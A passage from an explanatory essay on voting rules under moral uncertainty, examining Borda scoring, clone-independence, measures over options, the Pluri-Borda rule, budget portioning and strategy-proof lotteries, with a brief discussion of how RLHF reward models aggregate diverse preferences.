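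Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, measure how much this helps. They assume that values lie between 0 and 1, and that the probability of ranking x above y is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is x's lead over y in value and β measures how accurate the rankings are. If β is 5, a voter puts an option that is better by 0.1 ahead about 62% of the time, and one that is better by the full 1 ahead about 99% of the time. In the limit of a very large number of voters, they prove that:

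Distortion of Borda scoring ≤ β × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For β = 5, the new bound on distortion is about 5.1, regardless of the number of options. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang had already proved a weaker bound, which grows with the square of β, in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025). They also showed that the distortion of Borda scoring must grow at least roughly as fast as β, so the new bound is close to the best possible.

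Plurality does much worse under the same assumptions. Alipour and Goyal show that its distortion grows exponentially with β or in proportion to the number of options, whichever is smaller. Noise therefore reverses the earlier result and makes using the whole ranking an advantage. As rankings become more accurate, though, the bound for Borda scoring rises without limit, because voters then reliably rank one option above another even when they barely prefer it.

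This is a good defence of Borda scoring for large populations, but it doesn't apply to a person deciding between a few moral theories. Julia has one ranking from each of three theories. She may misjudge what a theory implies, but she can't collect thousands of independent rankings from utilitarianism and see how often two options switch order.

Developers of language models do collect many noisy comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns a score for each response, and developers train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people with different values make the comparisons, the standard method of learning the scores puts the responses in Borda order. In their example, a college admissions chatbot learns to give less information about Pell Grants,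 a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer other content, and the scores don't reflect how much the information matters to low-income users. Gölz and colleagues show that the loss can be greater in RLHF than in an election with equally noisy voters, because developers also keep the trained model close to the original one. The distortion can then grow exponentially with β, and under some ways of choosing which responses to compare, it has no limit even when β is fixed. In a later paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues analyse a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards, and defend RLHF as a "decent utilitarian aligner".

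## What counts as one option, and how much it counts

Borda scoring rates each option by counting the options ranked above and below it, so someone has to list the options first. Two people can describe the same situation with lists of different lengths, and the winner can depend on which list is used. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the trolley problem, which they credit to the philosopher Graham Oddie.

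Sophie sees a runaway train heading for five workers. She can do nothing (A), flick a switch that sends the train down another track, where it will kill one worker (B), or push a large man in front of the train, which will kill him but stop the train (C). She has 40% credence in utilitarianism, 30% in a simple Kantian theory that treats flicking the switch and pushing the man as equally wrong, and 30% in a more sophisticated Kantian theory on which pushing him is worse. The table shows each option's Borda score under each theory, multiplied by Sophie's credence in that theory.

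| Theory and ranking | Weight | A: do nothing | B: flick | C: push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: B, C, A | 40 | −80 | 80 | 0 |
| Simple Kantian: A, then B and C tied | 30 | 60 | −30 | −30 |
| Sophisticated Kantian: A, B, C | 30 | 60 | 0 | −60 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 50 | −90 |

Sophie should flick the switch. Now suppose she can flick it to the left (B′) or to the right (B″), with the same result. Every theory ranks the two flicks as equal.

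| Theory | Weight | A: do nothing | B′ and B″: flick, each | C: push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 40 | −120 | 80 | −40 |
| Simple Kantian | 30 | 90 | −30 | −30 |
| Sophisticated Kantian | 30 | 90 | 0 | −90 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 50 | −160 |

Doing nothing now wins, so Sophie should let five people die because the switch moves in two directions.

The change comes from the pairwise margins. Doing nothing beats flicking the switch by 60 to 40, a margin of 20, and it beats pushing the man by the same margin. Flicking beats pushing by 70, since two theories prefer it and the third is neutral. Adding the second flick gives doing nothing another win by 20, while the two flicks tie and add nothing to each other's scores.

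Each extra copy of an option changes every other option's score by that other option's margin over the one copied. A second way of doing nothing, such as sitting down instead of standing, would also make doing nothing win, by 40 to 30. A second way of pushing the man would put flicking the switch ahead, 120 to 60.

### Clones

The left and right flicks are *clones*, options whose differences don't matter to any value system. Elections have a problem like this when similar candidates split the first-place votes.

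In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed a condition to exclude such effects, called *independence of clones*. *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice* (Nehring 2018) follows Tideman in calling a set of options a cluster of clones if every voter ranks any outside option the same way relative to all the members. Clones need not be exact copies, so a voter can rank some members above others, as long as no outside option comes between them. The condition requires that adding or removing members of a cluster, while keeping at least one, never changes whether an outside option wins.

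Sophie's case shows that Borda scoring violates the condition even for exact copies. The violations can be worse when everyone agrees that some members of the cluster are inferior. In the star systems example, the welfarist ranking has weight 0.6 and the preservationist ranking 0.4, and settlement beats wilderness by 0.4 to −0.4. Suppose a preservationist adds two options: wilderness with one moon pointlessly wrecked, and wilderness with two moons wrecked. Both value systems rank these just below untouched wilderness.

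Untouched wilderness beats each new option by the full weight of 1, so its score rises to 1.6. Settlement beats each by only 0.2, so its score rises to 0.8. Wilderness now wins, although nobody wants the wrecked moons and neither side has changed its ranking of the original three uses.

Nehring points out that adding options to the list can make any option win, as long as it is not *Pareto dominated*, meaning that no one rival ranks above it on every ranking. We add options that everyone ranks just below the one we want to win. Our option beats each addition with all the weight. A rival beats each addition only by its margin over our option, which is smaller because at least one ranking doesn't place the rival above our option. With enough additions, our option must win. In a negotiation, this gives whoever writes the list a lot of power.

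Nehring gives an even more extreme example in *Impartial Ordinalism*. Ninety-nine percent of voters rank a first, b second and a long list of other options below them. The other 1% rank b first, the long list next and a last. If there are 100 other options, a scores 99 × 101 − 101 = 9,898 and b scores 99 × 99 + 101 = 9,902. Borda scoring picks b, although 99% of voters prefer a and everyone ranks the other 100 options below b.

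Nehring thinks that whether the added options are evidence about a and b depends on what we know about those options. If we know the options only by their labels, then one project's doing better than another against many others may be a slight reason to prefer it. But if the added options are obviously one of the original projects with a few pennies thrown away, we could have predicted their places in the rankings, so we learn nothing new from them. Someone choosing between moral theories' recommendations is usually in the second position, since she knows what her options are.

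### Giving options a size

MacAskill and colleagues respond that Borda scoring should add up the sizes of the options ranked above and below a given option, rather than count them. The sizes come from a measure that gives the whole set of options a size of 1.

MacAskill credits this idea to Owen Cotton-Barratt. In a 2014 interview with Muehlhauser, *Will MacAskill on Normative Uncertainty*, he explained that drinking tea tomorrow takes up more of the space of possibilities than drinking tea tomorrow at 3pm with one's left hand. The book compares the space of possibilities to a shape on a page, with options as regions of it. Drawing a line through a region divides it in two but leaves the total area the same. The size of an option is not the decision-maker's estimate of how likely she is to choose it.

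The weighted score has a simple pairwise form:

Score of x = Σ (size of y) × (margin of x over y), added over all other options y

If Sophie's three options each have size 1/3, the scores are:

- **Do nothing:** 20 × 1/3 + 20 × 1/3 = 13⅓
- **Flick the switch:** −20 × 1/3 + 70 × 1/3 = 16⅔
- **Push the man:** −20 × 1/3 − 70 × 1/3 = −30

These are the original scores divided by three. When we split the flick into left and right, each version gets half of its size, or 1/6. Doing nothing then scores 20 × 1/6 + 20 × 1/6 + 20 × 1/3, which is still 13⅓. The other scores don't change either, so flicking the switch still wins. An unequal split, such as 1/4 and 1/12, would give the same result.

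Sizes also let us score infinitely many options. If infinitely many options rank below x, we can't count them, but their sizes can still have a finite total. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of sizes 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1/2. If the options above x have a total size of 0.3, then x scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 on that theory.

Variance voting, their method for theories with intensities, needs the same repair. In their example, one theory values options A, B, C and D at 18, 16, 6 and 0, and another values them at 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both have a variance of 54. If we count D as two options, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, so to make them equal again we have to shrink the second theory's values by about 5% relative to the first's. If the first theory has a weight of 39% and the second 61%, D wins before the split but A wins after it. If the two versions of D divide its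 original size between them, the variances stay at 54 and D still wins.

A measure also makes variance voting usable for many theories with no best or worst option. On the total view in population ethics, for instance, we can always improve a world by adding another happy person. Lockhart's method can't equalize unbounded ranges, but the variance can still be finite if extreme values take up little enough of the space of options.

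### The size of the losing option

In a footnote, MacAskill and colleagues say that giving Sophie's three options unequal sizes would not affect their argument. This is true of their point about splitting, because splitting the flick never changes the scores, whatever the initial sizes. But the sizes do affect which option wins.

Let the sizes of doing nothing, flicking and pushing be a, b and c. Doing nothing scores 20b + 20c, and flicking scores −20a + 70c. Flicking therefore wins when:

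−20a + 70c > 20b + 20c

50c > 20(a + b)

Since the sizes add up to 1, a + b = 1 − c. So the condition becomes 50c > 20 − 20c, or c > 2/7.

Sophie should never push the man, since no theory ranks that above flicking the switch and two rank it lower. But the size of that option, c, determines whether she should do nothing or flick the switch. The sizes of those two options matter only through their total. With equal sizes, c is 1/3, just above the threshold of about 0.286, so flicking the switch wins. If doing nothing and flicking the switch each have size 0.4 and pushing the man has size 0.2, doing nothing wins by 12 to 6.

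This makes the choice of measure very important. Tarsney doubts that any natural measure would avoid making the result implausibly sensitive to irrelevant facts about the situation. Trying some candidates on Sophie's case shows the difficulty.

If we measure an option by the range of bodily movements that would carry it out, irrelevant physical details can change what someone ought to do. A lower railing, for example, would give Sophie more ways to push the man. If this raised the size of that option from 0.25 to 0.3, she would have to flick the switch instead of doing nothing, even though the height of the railing does not affect whether it is permissible to divert the train.

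We could instead use the probability that Sophie will choose each option, though MacAskill and colleagues don't propose this. Someone who would never consider pushing the man would then have to let the five workers die, while a more violent person would have to save them.

Another possibility is to give every morally distinct option the same size, and to treat two options as distinct if some theory ranks one above the other. This correctly treats the two flicks as one option. But if Sophie thought there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that a theory ranking flicking left higher was right, she would have to count them as two. Doing nothing would then win, even though the theory itself had almost no weight.

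Even a fixed measure doesn't remove the effect of inferior variants. Suppose settlement, research and wilderness each have size 1/3, and we divide wilderness into six versions of equal size, from untouched to badly vandalized. Both value systems agree on how to rank the six. Untouched wilderness gains 5/18 from beating the other five and loses 0.2 × 2/3 to settlement and research, so it scores about 0.144. Settlement scores 0.133, so untouched wilderness wins. Splitting an option leaves the result unchanged only if every value system considers the parts equally good.

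If we also divided settlement and research into six versions each, from best to worst, the best version of each would gain the same 5/18 and settlement would win again. So we need to describe every option in equal detail, but there's no obvious standard for how much detail to use.

These problems also weaken the objection that My Favourite Theory depends on how we count theories. MacAskill and colleagues anticipate the reply that Borda scoring likewise depends on how we count options. They answer that a measure solves that problem in a principled way, and they see no similar solution for theories. But their answer depends on having a suitable measure, and they don't say which one to use.

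### Letting the rankings set the sizes

Nehring takes a different approach, in which an option's importance as a point of comparison comes from the rankings themselves. The *Pluri-Borda rule* weights each comparison by the other option's share of first places:

Score of x = Σ (share of first places for y) × (margin of x over y)

This is the formula for Borda scoring with a measure, but it uses first places instead of sizes. If we pick two voters at random, the highest-scoring option is the one the first voter is most likely to prefer to the second voter's favourite, with a tie counting as half. An option with few or no first places can still win if it does well against other people's favourites.

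Two requirements determine these weights. Dominated options must get no weight, and when two groups of voters are combined, the new weights must be the average of the two groups' weights, in proportion to the groups' sizes. If everyone in a group has the same ranking, their favourite dominates every other option and must get all the weight. Any electorate can be divided into such groups, so each option's weight must equal its share of first places.

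The rule handles the examples with inferior variants. In the 99% case, a and b have all the first places, so the 100 other options have no effect and a wins. The wrecked-moon options don't help wilderness either. In the Judge case, the retrial still wins with a score of about 22, ahead of the innocent verdict at −2 and the guilty verdict at −20.

In Sophie's case, though, the Pluri-Borda rule doesn't give the answer that equal sizes restored, which was to flick the switch. Doing nothing has 60% of the first places, flicking has 40% and pushing has none. Doing nothing therefore scores 20 × 0.4 = 8 and flicking scores −20 × 0.6 = −12, so Sophie should do nothing. Splitting the flick into two versions doesn't change this result if they share its first places. If we thought that flicking was the right answer and that splitting it was the mistake, the Pluri-Borda rule gives the wrong result with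 or without the split.

It also has drawbacks that ordinary Borda scoring doesn't. Suppose the ranking a > b > c has 51% of the weight, b > c > a has 25%, and c > b > a has 24%. Option a is the first choice of a majority, but b wins by about 11.5 to 1. Borda scoring would also pick b.

The example causes two further problems for the Pluri-Borda rule:

- **It violates Tideman's condition.** Options b and c are a cluster of clones, since a is either above both or below both on every ranking. Without c, a would win by 51 to 49. Nehring shows that the rule meets a weaker version of the condition, which applies only when the weight divides equally between any two members of the cluster. This covers the left and right flicks.
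- **Raising an option can make it lose.** Suppose the 24% move b from second place to first, above c. Option c then has no first places left, so b's large victory over it no longer counts, and a wins.

Nehring accepts the second result because moving b up also changes the relevance of c, while the usual intuition is that b should benefit from moving up if everything else stays the same. This is a fair explanation of why the rule behaves this way, but b's new supporters would have reason to complain.

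For moral uncertainty, there is an even more serious problem. MacAskill and colleagues' main argument for Borda scoring is that it satisfies Updating Consistency, and the Pluri-Borda rule doesn't. Suppose someone has credence in three theories:

- 50% in a theory that ranks four options a, b, d, c.
- 40% in a theory that ranks them d, c, a, b.
- 10% in a theory that ranks them d, b, a, c.

The Pluri-Borda rule scores b at −0.40 and c at −0.60, so b ranks above c. The decision-maker then gives a third of her credence to a new theory that ranks the options a, b, c, d, and reduces her credence in the other theories proportionally. Although the new theory also ranks b above c, c now overtakes b, with a score of about −0.42 against −0.47. This happens because the new theory adds to a's first-place rankings, and c does better than b against a.

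Nehring doesn't claim that these are the ideal weights. Another weighting, based on a lottery over the options that is chosen so that no option is expected to beat it, fully satisfies Tideman's condition. But the resulting rule, the *essential set*, makes at least three options acceptable whenever no option beats or ties with all the others. In Jason's Hiring Decision, all three applicants would be acceptable, as they were under the uncovered set.

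### Available options and conceivable options

So far, we have scored each option only against the others available in the situation. MacAskill and colleagues, following Sen, call this the *narrow* approach. On the *broad* approach, we score each option against every conceivable option, including those nobody can choose. The difference matters because, under narrow scoring, removing a losing option can change the winner.

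In the Hiring Decision, for example, Jason's credences give applicant C 110 points, A 100 and B 90, so he should hire C. If A then takes another job, B beats C by 60 to 40. Jason should now hire B instead, even though the only change is that an applicant he wasn't going to hire has dropped out.

This violates *Contraction Consistency*, which requires that the winners stay the same when we remove only losing options. In the interview with Muehlhauser, MacAskill compares such violations to choosing blueberry ice cream over strawberry, then switching to strawberry on learning that the restaurant also has chocolate. He says this seems irrational, partly because it could then be worth spending resources to find out about an option you know you won't take. Jason would likewise have reason to check whether A is still available before making C an offer.

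MacAskill thinks we have to accept the problem because it affects every method modelled on voting. It is hard to avoid in Jason's case because the three applicants form a cycle, so whichever one we choose, another beats them. If we remove the remaining applicant, a majority of the weight favours switching to the one who beats our choice. Any rule that picks a single winner and follows the majority between two options must therefore violate Contraction Consistency here.

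But this defence doesn't cover Sophie's case, which has no cycle. Doing nothing beats both other options head to head, so any Condorcet method selects it whether or not she can push the man. With narrow Borda scoring and equal sizes, she should flick the switch if she can push the man and do nothing if she can't. Borda scoring therefore violates Contraction Consistency in cases where other methods don't.

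MacAskill and colleagues consider two reasons for caring about these violations. The first is that they might lead to a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look worthwhile but together leave someone worse off. Comparing two options at a time, Jason would prefer A to B, C to A and B to C, so he might pay for each trade and end up where he started. They find such arguments doubtful, and cite work by the philosopher Arif Ahmed questioning whether people with cyclic preferences can be exploited this way.

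The other reason is tactical voting. If the virtue theory's ranking were B, A, C instead of A, B, C, B would win with 120 points to C's 110. A voter whose true ranking was A, B, C could therefore get their second choice instead of their third by misreporting it. This would matter only if the three rankings came from people, such as members of a hiring committee, rather than from moral theories.

Neither reply deals with Gustafsson's objection that Borda scoring can recommend a series of choices that is worse on every theory. This problem arises because narrow scoring starts afresh with each new set of options, and it can occur without a cycle or anyone trying to exploit the decision-maker.

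Broad scoring satisfies Contraction Consistency because every option keeps the same score in every situation. But MacAskill and colleagues object that nobody could use it. To score the three applicants, Jason would have to know what fraction of all conceivable options each theory ranks above and below hiring each applicant. MacAskill and colleagues also think narrow scoring can deal better with theories that leave some options incomparable, presumably because it can ignore incomparability among options that aren't available.

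MacAskill told Muehlhauser about a further objection to the broad approach. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a theory that ranks A above B and 1% in a theory that ranks B above A. If only A and B are available, it seems obvious that she should choose A. But on the broad approach, the choice also depends on the total size of the options ranked between them. If that size is 0.005 on the first theory and 0.9 on the second, B wins, since 0.01 × 0.9 is greater than 0.99 × 0.005. MacAskill calls this "faking" cardinality, because it treats the amount of space between two options as a measure of how much better one is than the other.

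Narrow scoring does the same thing with a shorter list, as in the earlier example of the massacre and the 99 donations. The difference is that under broad scoring, even a choice between two options depends on such gaps.

MacAskill and colleagues settle on narrow scoring, but say that they are not confident and that it would be reasonable to prefer the broad version because of Contraction Consistency. The broad version makes it even harder to choose a measure, because Sophie could no longer assume that her options have equal sizes and then calculate. Suppose each option takes up very little space and the two Kantian theories have the same gap between doing nothing and flicking the switch. Then she should flick it only if the utilitarian gap is more than one and a half times as large. To find out, she would have to compare how many of all conceivable acts fall between those two options on each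 theory.

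## Turning Borda scores into shares of a resource

MacAskill and colleagues use Borda scores only to rank options by how appropriate they are. Because the scores are numbers, we might be tempted to use them also to divide a resource, such as a thousand star systems, among its possible uses. We could give each use a share proportional to its score. Or we could treat every possible division as an option, score all the divisions, and choose the one with the highest score.

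### Shares in proportion to points

Suppose three value systems rank three uses of a resource, A, B and C, as Julia's theories rank her verdicts in the Judge case. With 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for last, A gets 70 points, B gets 134 and C gets 96, for a total of 300. Their shares of the resource are then 23.3%, 44.7% and 32%.

If we award 3, 2 and 1 points instead, every use gains 100 points and the total rises to 600. This doesn't change which use wins, but it does change the shares, as the table shows.

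| Points for first, second and last place | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 23.3% | 44.7% | 32.0% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 28.3% | 39.0% | 32.7% |
| 12, 11, 10 | 32.4% | 34.4% | 33.2% |
| 1.3, 0.3, −0.7 | 0% | 71.1% | 28.9% |

The uses are in the same order in every row, because we add the same amount to each use's score and then divide by the same total. But B's share can be anything from just over a third to 71.1%, depending on where we put the zero. Centred scores can't be turned into shares this way, because they add up to zero and we can't divide by zero.

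The best argument for the first row is that a use everyone ranks last should get nothing, so last place must be worth zero. The first row also gives a sensible result when there are two uses. If the welfarist ranking has weight 0.6 and the preservationist ranking 0.4, settlement gets 60% of the star systems and wilderness gets 40%. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, settlement would get only 53.3%.

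Even so, proportional shares are hard to defend when there are more than two uses. Suppose only one value system has any weight, and it ranks settlement first, research second and wilderness last. Settlement gets two thirds of the star systems and research gets the other third, even though that value system prefers settlement to research for every star system. With n uses, first place earns n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 points on each ranking, so even a use that every value system ranks first gets only 2/n of the resource, or a fifth if there are ten uses.

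Clones make things worse. Suppose we count B as two uses that every value system ranks as tied, and give each tied use the average of the points for the places they share. First place is now worth 3 points.

- A gets 35 × 3 = 105 points.
- Each version of B gets 35 × 1.5 + 34 × 2.5 + 31 × 1.5 = 184 points.
- C gets 34 × 1 + 31 × 3 = 127 points.

The two versions of B have 368 of the 600 points, so B's combined share rises from 44.7% to 61.3%. A's share falls to 17.5% and C's to 21.2%. Copying an option can make it lose when we are picking a single winner, but with proportional shares, every copy adds points of its own. Ten copies of A, which starts with the fewest points, would together receive 78.8% of the resource.

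We can remove this effect with a measure over options, which assigns a size to each use of the resource. A use's percentile in a ranking is the total size of the uses below it plus half the total size of those level with it, including itself. If each use gets a share proportional to its size times its weighted average percentile, splitting a use in two doesn't change its combined share. With three uses of equal size, the shares are 26.7%, 40.9% and 32.4%, the same as if first, second and third place were worth 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 points.

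But now the sizes largely determine the shares. If every value system were indifferent between all the uses, each use would get a share equal to its size. A use that took up 80% of the measure would get 64% of the resource even if every value system ranked it last. The measure is hard enough to justify when it only decides close contests, and here it affects the result even more.

### Scoring whole divisions

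Dividing a resource in proportion to Borda points uses the points for something they weren't designed to do. A more principled approach keeps Borda scoring as a way of choosing one option and makes each option a complete division of the resource. Suppose each party ranks divisions only by the size of its own share. The derivations below are original, not published results.

With two parties, each division is fixed by the first party's share, x. Let s(x) be the division's Borda score on the first party's ranking, which is the total size of the divisions that give this party less than x, minus the total size of those that give it more. The second party ranks the divisions in exactly the opposite order, so the score on its ranking is −s(x). If the weights are w₁ and w₂:

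Total score = w₁ × s(x) − w₂ × s(x) = (w₁ − w₂) × s(x)

If the weights are equal, the total is zero for every x, so giving everything to one party ties with an even split, whatever measure we use. This is an instance of Cancellation, since for any two divisions, half the weight favors each.

If the first party has more weight, the best division is the one with the highest s(x). Since s(x) rises with x, that division gives the first party the whole resource, even if its weight is only 50.1%. The only exception is a measure that assigns zero size to some range of divisions, which can leave a few others tied for first.

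With three parties, the rankings are no longer opposites, and the measure starts to matter. We can picture every division as a point in an equilateral triangle. Each corner gives everything to one party, and that party's share falls steadily from 1 at its corner to 0 on the opposite side. Under a uniform measure, the size of a set of divisions is proportional to its area.

The divisions that give a party more than x form a smaller triangle at that party's corner. Its sides are 1 − x times as long as those of the full triangle, so its area is (1 − x)² times as large. Everything else gives the party x or less, and the divisions that give it exactly x form a line with no area. The percentile of a division that gives a party the share x is therefore:

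Percentile = 1 − (1 − x)²

The Borda winner is the division with the highest weighted average percentile. If the weights are equal, the winner is the equal split, where each party's percentile is 5/9, or about 55.6%. Splitting the resource equally between two parties gives percentiles of 75%, 75% and 0, with an average of 50%. Giving everything to one party gives an average of 33.3%.

With unequal weights, we minimize the weighted sum of (1 − share)² over the parties. At the best division, moving a little of the resource from one party to another can't lower this sum, so weight × (1 − share) must be the same for every party that gets anything. Since the three shares add up to 1, the three values of (1 − share) add up to 2. For weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, those values are 0.387, 0.645 and 0.968, so the shares are 61.3%, 35.5% and 3.2%.

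Going from no share to a tenth raises a party's percentile by 19 points, while going from nine tenths to the whole raises it by only one, because few points in the triangle lie near any corner. The resulting divisions therefore look like a bargain in which each party cares most about its first few star systems, though we haven't assumed that. A party that needs every last star system for its project has the same ranking, and gets the same percentile, as one that has little use for more than a few. If each party's value rose in direct proportion to its share, and we added up those values with the same weights, the party with the largest weight would get everything.

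A different measure gives different shares. For example, we could pick a random point on a sphere of radius 1 and let the three parties' shares be the squares of its coordinates, which always add up to 1. By a result that goes back to Archimedes, the absolute value of each coordinate is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The percentile for a share x is then √x, and the winning shares are proportional to the squares of the weights.

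| Weight | Share, uniform measure | Share, sphere measure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61.3% | 65.8% |
| 30% | 35.5% | 23.7% |
| 20% | 3.2% | 10.5% |

The smallest party's share more than triples, although the weights and rankings are the same. The uniform measure is simpler to describe, but the rankings give no reason to prefer it.

The uniform measure also leaves small parties with very little. If the weights were 50%, 31% and 19%, the third party would get nothing. A small party's share also depends heavily on whether its opponents are organized as one party or two. Suppose the weights are 50%, 30% and 20%, and the largest party splits into two parties with 25% each, which then care only about their own shares. With n parties, the percentile for a share x is 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹, and the winning division gives the two halves 51.1% between them instead of 61.3%. The party with 30% of the weight gets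 32.1%, and the party with 20% gets 16.8%, more than five times what it had before the split.

With three or more parties, no measure that treats them alike and has a smooth density can make each party's share equal its weight. For shares to match weights at the best division, a party's percentile would have to rise at a rate proportional to 1/x, where x is its share. That rate grows so fast near zero that the percentile would have to rise by an infinite amount, but a percentile can't go above 1.

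Shares that equal the parties' weights are much easier to get if each party proposes a division and we average the proposals. *Settling the Score* (Elkind, Greger and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of combining proposed divisions and finds that the simple average does best on fairness. If three parties with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% each proposed taking everything, the weighted average would give them exactly those shares. But a proposal specifies amounts, so this method no longer relies on rankings alone, and the weights determine the result directly.

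### Published rules for dividing a budget

Social choice theorists call dividing a shared budget among projects *portioning*. *Portioning using ordinal preferences* (Airiau, Aziz and colleagues, 2023) studies how to do this when each voter only ranks the projects. The voters it considers care about which projects get money, as the welfarist and the preservationist do.

In their example, five employees divide their company's donation among charities a, b, c, d and e. Three of them rank the charities a, b, c, d, e. Ingrid ranks them e, b, c, d, a, and John ranks them c, a, e, d, b. The simplest rule gives each employee a fifth of the money to spend on their favourite. Airiau and colleagues call this *random dictatorship*, because each charity's share equals its chance of being chosen if one employee, drawn at random, decided everything.

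They call shares in proportion to Borda points *proportional Borda*. Three other rules measure each employee's benefit as the average of the points the employee gives the charities, weighted by the money each charity receives. *Borda-utilitarianism* maximizes the sum of these benefits, *Borda-egalitarianism* maximizes the smallest one, and *Borda-Nash* maximizes their product. The rules divide the donation as follows.

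| Rule | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 60% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Proportional Borda | 30% | 24% | 24% | 10% | 12% |
| Borda-utilitarianism | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Borda-egalitarianism | 0% | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Borda-Nash | 45.7% | 28.6% | 25.7% | 0% | 0% |

Proportional Borda gives 10% to d, although all five employees rank c above it. Borda-utilitarianism gives everything to the ordinary Borda winner, which Ingrid ranks last. Borda-egalitarianism gives every employee an average of 2.4 points, but it gives nothing to the favourite of three of the five employees. That favourite would still get nothing if thirty employees shared those three employees' ranking.

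Airiau and colleagues argue that Borda-Nash is fairer to groups. They start from the idea that each of n voters is entitled to 1/n of the budget, so a group of k voters is entitled to k/n. A division is unfair to a group if its members could do better by spending only their own share than they do under the current division of the whole budget.

"Better" has to be defined by rankings here. One way of spending money is at least as good for a voter as another if it puts at least as much money into her first choice, at least as much into her top two choices together, and so on down to her second-last choice. If this holds for everyone in the group, and at least one of these amounts is strictly larger for at least one member, the group has a complaint. The *SD-core* (SD stands for stochastic dominance) is the set of divisions that give no group a complaint.

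Borda-Nash and random dictatorship always pick a division in the SD-core. Proportional Borda can fail to do so even with just one voter, since with three projects it gives a third of the budget to her second choice. It easily meets a weaker condition, that if a voter ranks a project last, at least 1/n of the budget goes to other projects, where n is the number of voters. This is because it can never give any project more than 2/m of the budget, where m is the number of projects.

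The two methods differ widely on the Judge rankings too. Proportional Borda gives B 44.7% of the resource, while Borda-Nash gives B all of it if we count each value system's benefit in proportion to its weight. This is because every value system ranks B first or second, and neither A nor C has enough support to justify taking any of the resource from B.

With only two uses, Borda-Nash gives each one a share equal to the weight behind it, so the welfarist and the preservationist would divide the star systems 60 to 40. This result depends on giving last place zero points, so it doesn't by itself justify turning weights into shares. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, the same rule would give settlement 80%. Giving last place zero points, as Airiau and colleagues do, implies that voters don't care whether money goes to their last choice or stays unspent. A preservationist who regards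 settlement as a disaster would deny this.

Adding research as a third use shows how much the equal steps matter. Borda-Nash then gives the same score to a division of 60% settlement and 40% wilderness as to one of 20% settlement and 80% research. Suppose, as before, that the welfarist values settlement, research and wilderness at 10, 9 and 0, and the preservationist values them at 0, 6 and 10. Suppose also that value grows in proportion to the amount of resource. The first division is worth 6 to the welfarist and 4 to the preservationist, while the second is worth 9.2 and 4.8, so both prefer the second. If research were worth only 1 to each of them, the second division would be worth 2.8 and 0.8, and both would prefer the first. The two divisions score equally in both cases because the rankings are the same.

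Airiau and colleagues also try the rules on an invented set of rankings that roughly matches surveys from the 2017 French elections. The far-right party gets 23% of the seats in parliament under random dictatorship, 14% under proportional Borda and no seats under Borda-Nash. The centrist party that won the real election gets 27% under Borda-Nash, no seats under Borda-egalitarianism and every seat under Borda-utilitarianism. Airiau and colleagues conclude that none of the rules is clearly best, and that theory leaves the "right" choice of points "underdetermined".

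Another problem with Borda-Nash is that a project can lose funding when a voter ranks it higher. In a six-voter example from Airiau and colleagues, project c gets about 2.4% of the budget, but its share falls to zero when one voter moves it from last place to second. They reply that the rule aims to be fair to voters, not to projects. They prove that a voter who takes part never gets a result that is worse for her, by the stochastic dominance test, than if she had stayed away. This is similar to Updating Consistency but weaker, because the two results may be incomparable by that test.

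Proportional Borda satisfies a stronger condition, that giving a value system more weight never makes the result worse by that system's own ranking. The added weight moves the shares toward the division the system would produce on its own. By its ranking, no other proportional Borda division among the same uses is better, because no other ranking can give its top one, two or three uses more points in total than its own ranking does.

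### Lotteries that reward honesty

The same fact gives parties a reason to rank the uses honestly. When Borda scoring picks a single winner, a party can gain by lying. The party with 45% of the weight, which ranked three options x, y, z, made x win by pretending to rank y last, even though the other 55% ranked them y, x, z.

This lie would backfire if shares were proportional to points. With honest rankings, x gets 48.3% of the resource, y gets 51.7% and z gets nothing. If the smaller party reports x, z, y instead, x still gets 48.3%, but y, the party's second choice, falls to 36.7% and z, its last choice, rises to 15%.

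We can also read the percentages as each option's chance of winning a lottery. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) asks which rules of this kind are *strategy-proof*, meaning that no voter can ever raise her expected utility by misreporting her ranking, whatever her intensities are and however the others vote.

Gibbard gives two examples. In one, we draw a ballot from a hat and choose its top option. In the other, we draw two options from a hat and hold a majority vote between them. Lying can't help in the second case, because a false ranking matters only if it adds a vote for the option the voter likes less. On the Judge rankings, with votes in proportion to weight, drawing a ballot gives A, B and C chances of 35%, 34% and 31%. Drawing a pair gives them 0%, 66.7% and 33.3%, since B beats both rivals and C beats A.

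His theorem shows that every strategy-proof rule is a random mixture of *unilateral* rules, in which only one voter's ballot affects the result, and *duple* rules, in which only two options, fixed in advance, can win. The theorem assumes that voters can't express ties. When they can, other strategy-proof rules are possible, but on ballots without ties they must still behave like one of these mixtures.

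A lottery with chances proportional to Borda points fits the theorem. We can run it by drawing two options at random, drawing one ballot with probability proportional to its weight, and choosing whichever of the two options that ballot ranks higher. Each option's chance of winning is then its share of the total points, which gives 23.3%, 44.7% and 32% on the Judge rankings. Gibbard also cites a similar idea from Richard Zeckhauser, in which each voter puts several slips in a hat for her first choice and fewer for each choice after that. With two slips for first place, one for second and none for third, this is the Borda lottery for three options.

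According to Airiau and colleagues, Salvador Barberà showed that the Borda lottery is strategy-proof. But it sometimes picks an option that everyone ranks below another. Gibbard proves that with at least three options, a strategy-proof rule that never picks such an option must be a lottery over dictators, in which one voter, chosen with fixed probabilities, gets her first choice. If the rule must also never produce a lottery when everyone would prefer another, it must be a dictatorship, in which the same voter always gets her first choice.

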